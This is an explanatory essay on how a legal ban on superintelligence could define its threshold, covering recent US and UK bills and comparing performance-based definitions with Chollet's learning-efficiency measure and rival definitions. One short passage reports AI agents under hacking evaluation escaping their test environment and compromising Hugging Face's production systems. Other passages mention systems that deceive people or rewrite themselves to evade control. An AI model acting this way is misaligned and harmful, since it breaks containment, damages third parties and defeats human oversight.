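# Learning efficiency as a legal threshold for banning superintelligence

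## Why a ban on superintelligence needs a definition, and why uneven AI abilities make one hard

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would surpass people in general intellectual ability, not just at a single activity such as chess. The word usually refers to a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is also hypothetical and would match human reasoning. Several leading AI companies have said they aim to build superintelligence. Since 2025, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to ban it, largely because they doubt that people could correct or shut down a system more intelligent than they are.

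A ban on superintelligence has to describe something that is not generally agreed to exist yet, whereas a ban on a pesticide can name an existing molecule. The description must be precise enough for a company to tell which of its projects would be crimes. Most drafters have used a performance definition, which forbids systems that reach a chosen level, usually some version of human level, across a wide range of tasks. Such definitions work best when abilities improve together, but AI abilities improve unevenly.

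### What the current proposals would ban

The largest public appeal for a ban is the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. It has 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Five Nobel laureates signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. The signatories want a prohibition that lasts until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports the project. The one-sentence statement doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That description is enough for a petition, but it would be an extremely demanding legal test,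 because a system would have to beat the best person alive by a clear margin at nearly every cognitive task.

A few weeks earlier, two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill would require testing of advanced AI systems but would not ban superintelligence outright. Developers would have to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the models themselves on request. The programme would initially run for seven years, according to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack, and would give Congress evidence for stronger measures, up to national-level intervention if AI came close to superintelligence. *S. 2938*, a page on another tracker, LegisLetter, lists what the evaluators would look for: a system that works for long stretches without supervision,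 thinks at least as well as people do in most domains, and might rewrite itself to get round human control. If a system needs all three features to qualify, a highly capable program that only answers questions would not.

A year later, on 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill for an outright ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but a one-page summary described a ban on any system that met either of two tests. The first test, in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach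 that level. The second covers any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The full bill has since appeared, and the wording has changed. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The sponsors' release, which links to the text and also ran as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A system that only equals people met the wording of 3 September but does not meet the later one. The later wording also requires a majority of domains rather than "a broad range". The other test remains, now worded as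 the capacity to destroy or disempower humanity.

Besides superintelligence itself, the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to The Standard, a system would count as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the department's secretary would adjust every year. Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

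None of this is law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and in November it was still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. But Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November, according to HK01's Chinese-language report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Unpassed bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs and may well reword it again.

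In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026, based on a draft by the campaign group ControlAI. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because of its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition doesn't compare the system with human intellect. The bill also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors". According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), these are resources or inputs that could go into building a superintelligence, while the American precursors are traits of a system.

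More than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government has answered that it is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills rarely become law. This one was scheduled for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November 2026, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged it unlikely to go much further.

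The British definition and the "disempower humanity" test in the American bill have the advantage of targeting the harm directly. They would cover a system that could defeat the security services even if it was bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry. But an inspector cannot test for this ability by letting a system try to overthrow the government, so in practice officials would have to infer it from something they can measure. The most obvious measure is how the system compares with people on a range of tasks, which brings back the performance definition.

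### Jaggedness

Current AI systems have jagged abilities: they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking abilities escaped the test environment and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios reports that over a thousand agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took part and that they were looking for answers to an assignment. Very few human specialists could have done the same.

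A junior security analyst who spends a week inside an unfamiliar company's computer network gets better at the job and is still better the following Monday. AI agents ordinarily don't retain skill this way, because the neural network behind a language model normally stays fixed while the model works. An agent can write notes and reread them, but without those notes or further training, it starts its next assignment no more skilled than it started the last.

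If the law adopts the proposals' wording and forbids only systems that outperform people on essentially all cognitive tasks, one lasting weakness keeps a system legal, whatever else it can do. There is no particular reason to expect AI's weaknesses to disappear at the same time. Human abilities come together because people have similar bodies and childhoods and a shared evolutionary history, but AI abilities depend on what developers train for and how well the training works. The last weakness might disappear years after a system had become dangerous, or never. A developer could even leave one in place on purpose. The word "essentially" does leave room for a few trivial failures, as defenders of the phrase could reply, but somebody would have to decide which failures are trivial without any guidance from the statute.

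Loosening the phrase creates the opposite problem, because a system that matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" may already be on sale. Much depends on which people are used for comparison, and the summary of 3 September doesn't specify them. Current chatbots do well against an average adult at translation, programming and examination questions in law or medicine, which is a fairly broad range, but they do much worse against the best specialist in each field. The sponsors plainly don't think they are outlawing ordinary chatbots. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. Read literally, their first wording might have gone further than they wanted.

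Whether a system beats people in "most domains" depends on how the regulator divides up the domains. Suppose a regulator recognises ten, and a system beats people in six of them: mathematics, programming, translation, legal research, medical diagnosis and computer intrusion. It trails in the other four: managing staff, negotiating, running a project for months and picking up an unfamiliar job. The system is illegal because it leads in most domains. If the regulator instead treated mathematics and programming as a single domain of formal reasoning, and legal research and medical diagnosis as a single domain of professional knowledge, the same system would be legal, because it would lead in only four domains out of eight.

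A drafter could avoid this by writing the domains and their weights into the statute. That would make the threshold clear, but it would rest on a guess about which abilities will matter in future systems, and developers would know which scores to keep low. TechRadar notes that computers have outdone people at specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough abilities becomes unacceptable, and nobody has defined what counts as enough.

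### Skill and the ability to gain it

All these definitions are based on skill, meaning how well a system performs a task at a given moment. One could also measure how quickly it learns. Suppose one member of a bridge club has played every week for twenty years, while another has never played cards, loses badly on the first evening, and is winning by the tenth. Scores from the first evening would correctly show that the veteran is more skilled, but they wouldn't show which of the two learns faster. Learning speed would be the better guide if the club were about to take up a game new to both.

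A fair judgment of learning also depends on what each player started with. If the newcomer had spent years playing whist, which has a similar structure, ten evenings would be less impressive. Researchers call such a head start part of a learner's priors, and the ten evenings its experience. Learning efficiency is how much new skill a learner gains for the information or practice it uses.

The distinction matters for AI because developers can give a system skill through large amounts of training. A language model reads far more text than a person could in many lifetimes, so a high score may reflect that practice more than quick learning. François Chollet, an AI researcher, based a formal definition of intelligence on this observation, and the ARC-AGI tests apply a version of it by giving systems puzzles they should not have seen before.

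The law could instead forbid systems that learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do, or more efficiently by some stated margin, regardless of how many tasks they have already mastered. This would make uneven abilities less of a problem, because a fast learner can fill in its own gaps. If a system can learn to manage staff in an afternoon, it hardly matters that it was bad at this before, and the regulator no longer needs to count domains. But learning might turn out to be as uneven as skill, with a system learning to solve puzzles much faster than it learns to deal with people. The threshold could also miss a system that hardly learns at all after training but leaves the laboratory with enough hacking skill to do great damage.

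### What a prohibition threshold has to do

A prohibition threshold is the point beyond which the law forbids developing or deploying a system. It has to meet four requirements, whether it is based on skill, learning or something else.

- It must give notice. Where a reckless breach can mean 20 years in prison, developers need to know before they start a project whether it would cross the line. The 10²⁵ figure does this well, because a company can estimate the computing operations in a training run beforehand.
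- It must be testable. Two competent examiners who look at the same system should reach the same answer, and neither should have to let the danger happen in order to find out. "Capable of disempowering humanity" does poorly here.
- It must bite in time. A ban on development achieves little if the evidence arrives only after the system is running. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. The earlier the test, however, the more it has to predict, and the more often it will be wrong.
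- It must catch the right systems, which means the dangerous ones and as few others as possible. Here the computing figure is weak. It records how much work went into training, and a large but harmless scientific model could exceed it while a smaller and more dangerous system stayed below.

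## Chollet's definition: intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published his definition in November 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He wrote for researchers, not legislators, and wanted a measure that could compare AI systems with one another and with people. In 2023 he argued, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, that AI technology needs no more regulation than databases or transistors do, although reckless uses of it and monopolistic companies might need regulating.

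Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a scope of tasks, after allowing for its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalize on those tasks. Most of the paper's technical work makes these terms precise enough to put in a formula.

### How a developer can buy skill

Developers can raise a system's skill without making it any better at learning, either by giving it large amounts of training or by writing knowledge into it. The extreme case of the second method is a table that lists the right response to every situation. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, describes both methods as buying skill and warns that they mask how well the system itself generalizes.

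One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. When OpenAI then let the public play against it, some players well below champion level found strategies within days that beat it reliably. A professional would change tactics after losing twice to the same strategy, but OpenAI Five couldn't because its training had ended.

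Chollet therefore wanted to divide a system's achievement by the priors and experience that went into it.

### The learner and the program it produces

Chollet's formalism separates an intelligent system, which learns, from a skill program, which the system produces to do one task. If a woman writes a chess program, she is the intelligent system and the chess program is the skill program. The program may beat her every time, but she could write another one for draughts, which the chess program could not do.

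Learning a task goes as follows:

1. The task presents a situation, such as a position on a chessboard.
2. The intelligent system produces a skill program, which takes in the situation and returns a response, such as a move.
3. The task returns feedback on the response, and the intelligent system uses the feedback to change its own state. It can then produce a better skill program for the next situation.
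4. When training ends, the intelligent system hands over its last skill program and can't improve it any further. The examiner scores that program on a fresh set of situations, and the score is the skill.

Chollet's name for the whole sequence of training situations and feedback is the curriculum.

Chollet attributes intelligence only to the learner. In a 2019 podcast he called intelligence a process and skill the output of that process. The logician Yuri Gurevich quotes the remark in a dialogue with an imaginary former student, who objects that intelligence sounds more like a capacity. Oddly, Chollet's usage implies that a neural network that is no longer trained and keeps nothing from one task to the next is a skill program with no intelligence.

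*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) takes the opposite view. It describes a hypothetical language model that always gives correct answers in some domain, but can no longer learn because its developers have fixed its parameters. By the paper's definition, this model is intelligent within the domain. The paper places learning in a separate dimension called "diachronic capability", which roughly means ability over time. The two papers differ on whether to call the frozen model intelligent, not on what it can do.

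### Measuring knowledge by the length of programs

To divide skill by priors and experience, Chollet needed a common unit for all three. He took it from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

The algorithmic complexity H(s) of a string of symbols s is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

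Relative complexity, H(s₁ | s₂), is the length of the shortest program that produces s₁ when given s₂ as input. The second edition of a textbook may be as long as the first, but its complexity relative to the first is small, because the program only needs to contain the corrections.

A skill program is also a string, so it has a complexity. For a given task and required level of skill, the solution is the shortest skill program that reaches that level in the final examination. Its complexity, H(solution), is the amount of information needed to write it down. Chollet expresses generalization difficulty, priors and experience as fractions of H(solution).

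### Generalization difficulty, priors and experience

Generalization difficulty (GD) measures how far the training falls short of the examination. Take the shortest program that performs perfectly on the curriculum, and ask how much one must add or change to turn it into the solution:

GD = H(solution | best training program) ÷ H(solution)

Suppose a warehouse robot trains on stacking boxes and an examiner then tests it on the same kinds of boxes. Generalization difficulty (GD) is close to 0, however complex the stacking is, because the program that worked in training also works in the test. If the examiner uses sacks and barrels instead, the program needs new parts and GD rises towards 1.

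This version has a loophole. The engineers may have known that barrels were coming and written a barrel-handling routine into the robot beforehand. The robot would then cope with something absent from its training, but the engineers would have done the generalizing. Chollet therefore also defines a developer-aware version, which adds the system's starting state to what the programmer may use:

GD = H(solution | best training program, system at the start) ÷ H(solution)

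In the final formula, a situation counts as new only if neither the system nor its developers had met it, so the built-in routine now lowers generalization difficulty (GD). ARC Prize likewise asks for systems that adapt to problems their creators did not anticipate.

Priors (P) are the share of the solution that the system already has at the start:

P = [H(solution) − H(solution | system at the start)] ÷ H(solution)

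Only knowledge relevant to the task counts toward P. A robot with knowledge of French history but none of weight or balance has a P of about 0 for stacking boxes.

Experience (E) is the relevant information that the system receives during training. At each step, compare how much of the solution is missing before the new data arrive with how much is missing once they are available. Add up the reductions, and divide by the same amount as before:

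E = sum over steps of [H(solution | system) − H(solution | system, new data)] ÷ H(solution)

Data that are irrelevant or that the system has already absorbed add nothing to E. But if a system fails to absorb an example, the same information counts again the next time it appears, so slow learners accumulate a high E. Sample efficiency is a cruder measure because it counts redundant and informative examples equally.

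### The full measure and a toy case

Chollet gives two versions of the final formula. One asks how efficiently a system reaches the best skill it can achieve. The other, which he calls the sufficient case, asks how efficiently it reaches a level of skill that somebody has fixed in advance, and this is the more useful version for a legal threshold:

Intelligence = average over all tasks in the scope of [ task value × skill threshold × sum over curricula of ( probability of the curriculum × GD ÷ (P + E) ) ]

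Task value weights each task by how much the evaluator cares about it. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system scores zero for any task on which it never reaches the threshold.

Suppose two systems learn the same task and reach the same skill. For simplicity, set the task value, the threshold and the probability to 1.

| | GD | P | E | P + E | Score |
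|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| System B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | about 0.056 |

A and B reach the same skill, but A scores nine times as high. B started with four-fifths of the solution and A with only a fifth, and A also had to go further beyond its training. If A reached the threshold under only half of the possible curricula, weighted by probability, its score would drop to 0.25.

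Prior knowledge lowers the score in two ways: it raises P in the denominator and limits GD in the numerator. The part of the solution still missing after training can't exceed the part missing at the start, so the developer-aware GD can't exceed 1 − P, give or take a small constant. For B, with a P of 0.8, GD can be at most 0.2, which would give a score of only 0.22. As P approaches 1, the score approaches 0, so a system that already knows nearly everything about a task scores close to 0 on it, however skilled it is.

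Chollet intended this result, since he designed the measure so that adding knowledge to a system would not raise its score. A ban that used his formula would produce the same result, even though B can do everything A can do on this task, including any harm the task involves.

The formula also leaves out computing power, time and energy. Chollet mentions these as other kinds of efficiency one could measure, but his E counts only information. A system that spent a week trying billions of candidate programs would score the same as one that found the answer in a second from the same data.

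### A measure for human-like intelligence

A score only has meaning relative to a scope of tasks, and somebody has to choose both the scope and the task values. Chollet thinks this is unavoidable because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. A learner can do well on some kinds of problem only by being built for them, and he argues that this is true of people too.

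The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) highlights one of Chollet's examples, in which people are good at spotting a short route through a set of points but terrible at finding the longest one. The two problems are much the same for a computer. Human intelligence seems general to us partly because we rarely need to solve the problems we are bad at.

Chollet proposed measuring human-like intelligence, over tasks that people can do, instead of intelligence in the abstract. Measuring over a chosen scope of tasks also means that a system could score well on one scope and badly on another, which may bring jaggedness back.

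To compare a machine with people fairly, the examiner has to know what people start with. Chollet relied on a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, according to which infants have, or quickly acquire, a few basic systems for making sense of the world. He lists four groups of priors:

- **Objects and elementary physics.** The world consists of things that hold together, persist when out of sight and affect each other by contact.
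- **Agents and goals.** Some of those things act on purpose.
- **Numbers.** Small quantities can be counted, compared and added.
- **Geometry and topology.** Shapes have distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Adults from any country start equal on a task that needs only this knowledge, and a developer can legitimately build the same knowledge into a machine. People learn language, so a test of this kind can't depend on it. The list isn't settled. Spelke and Kinzler, the psychologists whose 2007 paper sets out the theory, suggest that there may be a fifth system, for recognising social partners.

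*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* calls the notion of a prior overrated. It questions whether minds work with priors at all and describes a prior as an awkward summary of someone's beliefs that researchers like because it suits their mathematics. This would be a good objection to a theory that the brain stores probability distributions, which is what "prior" means in statistics. But as Gurevich points out, AI researchers often use the word for any knowledge a system brings to a task, and Chollet's P needs only that looser sense.

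The post also leaves open whether an AI system needs priors similar to ours. Chollet has a reasonable answer, which is that he controls for priors to make comparisons fair. An engineer who wants a useful machine can give it any knowledge.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that the definition becomes anthropocentric if human behaviour is the standard. This is a real problem for Chen, who is looking for a definition that fits every kind of mind, but it matters very little for a ban because the bills in Congress already compare machines with people.

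### Does pretraining count as prior or experience?

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train it on an enormous amount of text before anyone gives it a particular task. Chollet's formula separates what a system knew beforehand from what it learned while acquiring a skill. Pretraining could count as either, depending on what one takes to be the system and when one starts measuring its learning.

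If the system is the finished model, and measurement starts when an examiner sets the first puzzle, then pretraining is part of the priors, P. Chollet's own description of language models fits this reading fairly well. In another passage that Willison quotes, he compares a model to a database of millions of small programs, and a prompt to a search query in it. Such a database is a very large stock of priors.

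Alternatively, the system could be the training procedure, with experience counted from when the network's weights are still random. *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (2020), a study of neural networks that learn to communicate about images, applies Chollet's terms this way, treating the network's weights as the skill program and the whole optimisation process as the intelligent system. On that reading, the pretraining text is experience, and the model that a company sells is a product of the intelligent system rather than the system itself.

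The choice could change the score even though the formula adds P and E together. If 0.7 of system B's knowledge moved from P to E, the denominator would still be 0.9, but the numerator could change, because GD depends on both the system's starting state and the best program for the curriculum. If the curriculum included pretraining, calculating GD would require knowing the shortest program that performs perfectly on a large part of the internet, and nobody knows what that program looks like.

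The more serious mistake would be to count pretraining in neither place. An examiner who showed a model three examples of a puzzle and recorded only those as its experience would be ignoring P. System B would then score 0.05 ÷ 0.1, or 0.5, the same as A scores when everything is counted, so a model that has read a thousand similar puzzles can easily look like a fast learner.

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) raises the same difficulty in the study of how children learn language. It distinguishes pre-training, which gives a network information that helps with a later task, from what it calls prior-training, which gives the network a general tendency to learn in a certain way. If ChatGPT did well on the paper's tests of language learning, researchers couldn't tell whether it had good learning tendencies or had already been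 trained on the language.

Chollet avoids the problem by choosing tasks on which pretraining hardly helps. If a puzzle needs only Core Knowledge and resembles nothing on the internet, pretraining adds little to either P or E, so it matters little which of the two it counts towards. This works only while the puzzles stay unfamiliar, and it doesn't help with ordinary tasks such as programming or negotiation, which pretraining data inevitably covers at length.

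### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can compute the algorithmic complexity of every string. If one could, a short second program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. But a string that a short program can print has a low complexity, which is a contradiction.

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable estimate of a string's complexity can always stay within a fixed margin of the true value. File compression gives an upper limit on the complexity, but it can't show how far below that limit the true value is.

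Gurevich's other objection is that GD depends on the choice of programming language. Mathematicians usually ignore this choice because switching languages changes any complexity by no more than a fixed constant, but adding a constant to both parts of a ratio can change it greatly. In his example, GD is 1 ÷ 100 in one language. In another, where every complexity is a million bits larger, it is 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so a task that needed hardly any generalization now seems to need nearly the maximum.

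In the toy case, if the solution is 100 bits long, adding a million bits to every complexity raises A's score from 0.5 to about 16,667 and B's from 0.056 to about 11,111. P and E are differences, so the extra million cancels in their numerators and only increases their denominators. A still scores higher, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of nine.

The obvious reply is to fix one language, chosen to contain as little built-in knowledge as possible. Gurevich has his student suggest this and accepts it in principle. A statute could specify such a language, as laws on weights and measures specify their instruments, but H would still not be computable.

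Other researchers have replaced H with something they can calculate. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) restricts skill programs to flow charts without loops and compares the charts. Its measure runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means the task was already in the training set. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) estimates how much a system would have to edit its internal model of the world to cope with something new. Both methods need a solution that one can write down and compare. A large language model's solution is spread across billions of numerical weights, and no one can read it off as a flow chart.

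Even if the score could be computed, no particular value would naturally mark the human level. The score has no upper limit, and a score of 1 only means that GD equals P + E. To find the human level, an examiner would have to apply the same formula to people, which means writing down a person's starting state as a string of symbols. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans", but in practice testers can only check this by giving people and machines the same tasks. The latest ARC-AGI test compares how many moves each needs, as a measure of action efficiency.

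Gurevich doesn't think losing the formula damages Chollet's approach much. Chollet proves no theorems with it, and Gurevich sees algorithmic information theory as more of an inspiration for the approach than its basis.

### Objections to the idea itself

Other criticisms would apply even if someone could compute the score. Chen observes that children learn better than adults in many studies, so a definition based on learning would imply that people grow less intelligent with age. Defenders can accept part of this. Psychologists already distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from accumulated knowledge, and find that fluid intelligence declines during adulthood while knowledge holds up much longer. Chollet says he means fluid intelligence. It may still be strange to call a child more intelligent than a professor, but a law could avoid this by describing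 her as a more efficient learner, which isn't strange.

Chen also argues that AI systems would score far higher than people because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. This argument depends on Chen's claim that Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing resources. The formula makes no such assumption, since it puts experience (E) in the denominator. A system that memorises 100,000 answers must first receive them, and all the relevant information in them counts towards E.

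The problem of crossing learning curves is harder to dismiss. Chen describes one student who learns quickly but slows down after mastering 90 per cent of a subject, and another who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Chollet's formula can rank their efficiency only after someone sets a skill threshold. A threshold of 80 per cent favours the quick starter, and one of 99 per cent may favour the other. A drafter who hoped to avoid arguing about skill levels would therefore have to choose one for every task in the scope.

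Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2010 and has a rival model called educability, about Chollet's definition. Valiant agreed that Chollet had a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponded to. He doubted that any model could match a word as broad as "intelligence", and thought the challenge was to show what important thing a model does capture. Legislators could avoid the dispute over the word by forbidding a measured rate of learning instead of using "intelligence" in the statute. They would still need to answer Valiant's question, because a court would want to know how that rate relates to the danger.

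## Other definitions based on learning, and how they differ

A law that bans systems above a certain rate of learning has to specify how to measure that rate. Chollet measures it in terms of information, dividing what a system achieves by the priors and experience it drew on. Other researchers who connect intelligence with learning measure different things, such as the reward a system collects or the time it takes, and a system can rank high on one measure and low on another.

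### Success across environments

The best-known alternative to Chollet's definition is an older one from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They reached it by collecting psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looking for common features. Most described an individual who has goals, tends to achieve them, and copes with situations that nobody could fully foresee.

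In this definition, an agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after a few rounds and changes the guess. Learning matters because the agent doesn't know beforehand which environment it is in.

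The formula adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Universal intelligence = sum over all environments of [ 2⁻ᴷ × V ]

V is the total reward, capped at 1, that the agent can expect in an environment. K is the environment's algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as H. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

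*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal to Occam's razor. The weights would be a poor basis for legislation in any case, because describing a hospital or a bank's computer network takes far more than 20 bits, so success there would add almost nothing to the score. The formula also does not deduct for prior knowledge. System B in the earlier toy case, which began with four-fifths of the solution, would probably collect its reward sooner than system A and score at least as high.

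Legg and Hutter considered speed. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while solving it eventually may take little intelligence, because trying enough possible answers often works. To show how much the timescale matters, they compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. The other explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at turn 640, and by turn 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900.

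Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to include an adjustable setting for how much early reward matters. They avoided one by capping total reward, so that the value of early rewards is fixed within each environment. This is mathematically tidy, but a legislator would still have to choose a timescale by choosing the environments.

### Scarce resources and unlimited ones

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system has to act before it knows everything relevant, and without the time or memory to work everything out.

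Wang arrived at this definition by asking that a working definition stay close to ordinary usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. A definition would be too broad if it included sorting or arithmetic programs, which most people don't call intelligent however useful they are, and too narrow if only humans could satisfy it. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, think the emphasis on adaptation is useful because it separates intelligence from stored competence and brute-force computation. A calculator or a search engine can outdo any person at its own task without adapting.

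Wang thinks intelligence is a matter of degree, but his one-line definition gives no unit for measuring it, so a drafter could not tell how many examples or hours would put a system over the threshold. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, accepts much of the definition but suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, partly because that is how people talk about animals and human experts. The case for counting success is stronger in a ban, because a system that got into a bank's network by trying every possible route would show little intelligence in Wang's sense but would do the bank just as much harm.

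Chen discusses a version of learning efficiency with nearly the opposite condition. Every agent starts with the same prior knowledge and hardware and has unlimited data, computing power and time, so agents differ only in how their learning algorithms work. Chen attributes this version to Chollet, but it is better treated as a separate definition. It would remove the advantage that large corporations get from owning more data. It also fits the way people talk about children, since they are more likely to call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts.

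An examiner could still measure efficiency when supplies are unlimited, by recording how much data each system used. Unlimited time is more of a problem because, as Legg and Hutter pointed out, a system that can try everything will eventually find a lot of answers. An examiner also can't give a finished language model the same prior knowledge as a person, because nobody knows how to remove exactly the right parts of what it has read. Chen rejects the definition, partly because it assumes so much.

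### Learners that outdo people

A ban on superintelligence needs a line between human-level and superhuman learning, which neither Wang nor Chen describes. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) come closer to describing one in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The group, which includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants the field to replace AGI as its goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). SAI is an intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The group measures it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

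They prefer a learning metric because defining intelligence by performance requires testing systems on an ever-growing list of tasks, whereas a definition based on adaptation specifies what to measure.

Goldfeder and colleagues test other definitions for feasibility, internal consistency and whether anyone could assess them. They call Legg and Hutter's infeasible, because no system with finite resources could be good at everything computable. They call Chollet's inconsistent on the narrow ground that he writes about "human-like general intelligence" while conceding that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they regard as a contradiction in terms. In their view, people are specialists in what evolution required of them. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is weak compared with a chess program that is not particularly hard to write.

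None of this affects Chollet's ratio, and Goldfeder and colleagues describe their own definition as most similar to his. A statute that avoided the word "general" would avoid the objection. Two other disagreements matter more:

- Chollet wants to measure progress against people. Goldfeder and colleagues think human performance is a useful reference point early on, but that fixing on it would limit tests to the things people happen to do.
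- Chollet's formula charges a system for what it already knows. Goldfeder and colleagues want a system to acquire a lot of generic knowledge beforehand, through training that finds patterns in unlabelled data, because this should make later adaptation faster. The same pretraining can therefore lower a system's score on Chollet's measure and raise it on theirs.

SAI would still need work before it could serve as a legal test. The definition covers tasks outside the human domain only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined, though they mention economic value and societal agreement as options. The phrase "any task humans can do" is at least as strict as the petition's "essentially all cognitive tasks", so a single task that a system could never learn well would keep it outside the definition. The main measure is speed and efficiency "under realistic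 resource constraints", but they don't specify how much computing power a system may use while it learns.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a similar picture of superintelligence, though he has not written it up as a formal definition. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a human being is not an AGI by the usual standard, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continuing to learn (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

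Sutskever imagined producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who doesn't know very much and could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether he meant that superintelligence is a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than a finished mind that already knows how, and Sutskever said yes. The phrase about every job is Patel's, and neither said how fast the learning would have to be.

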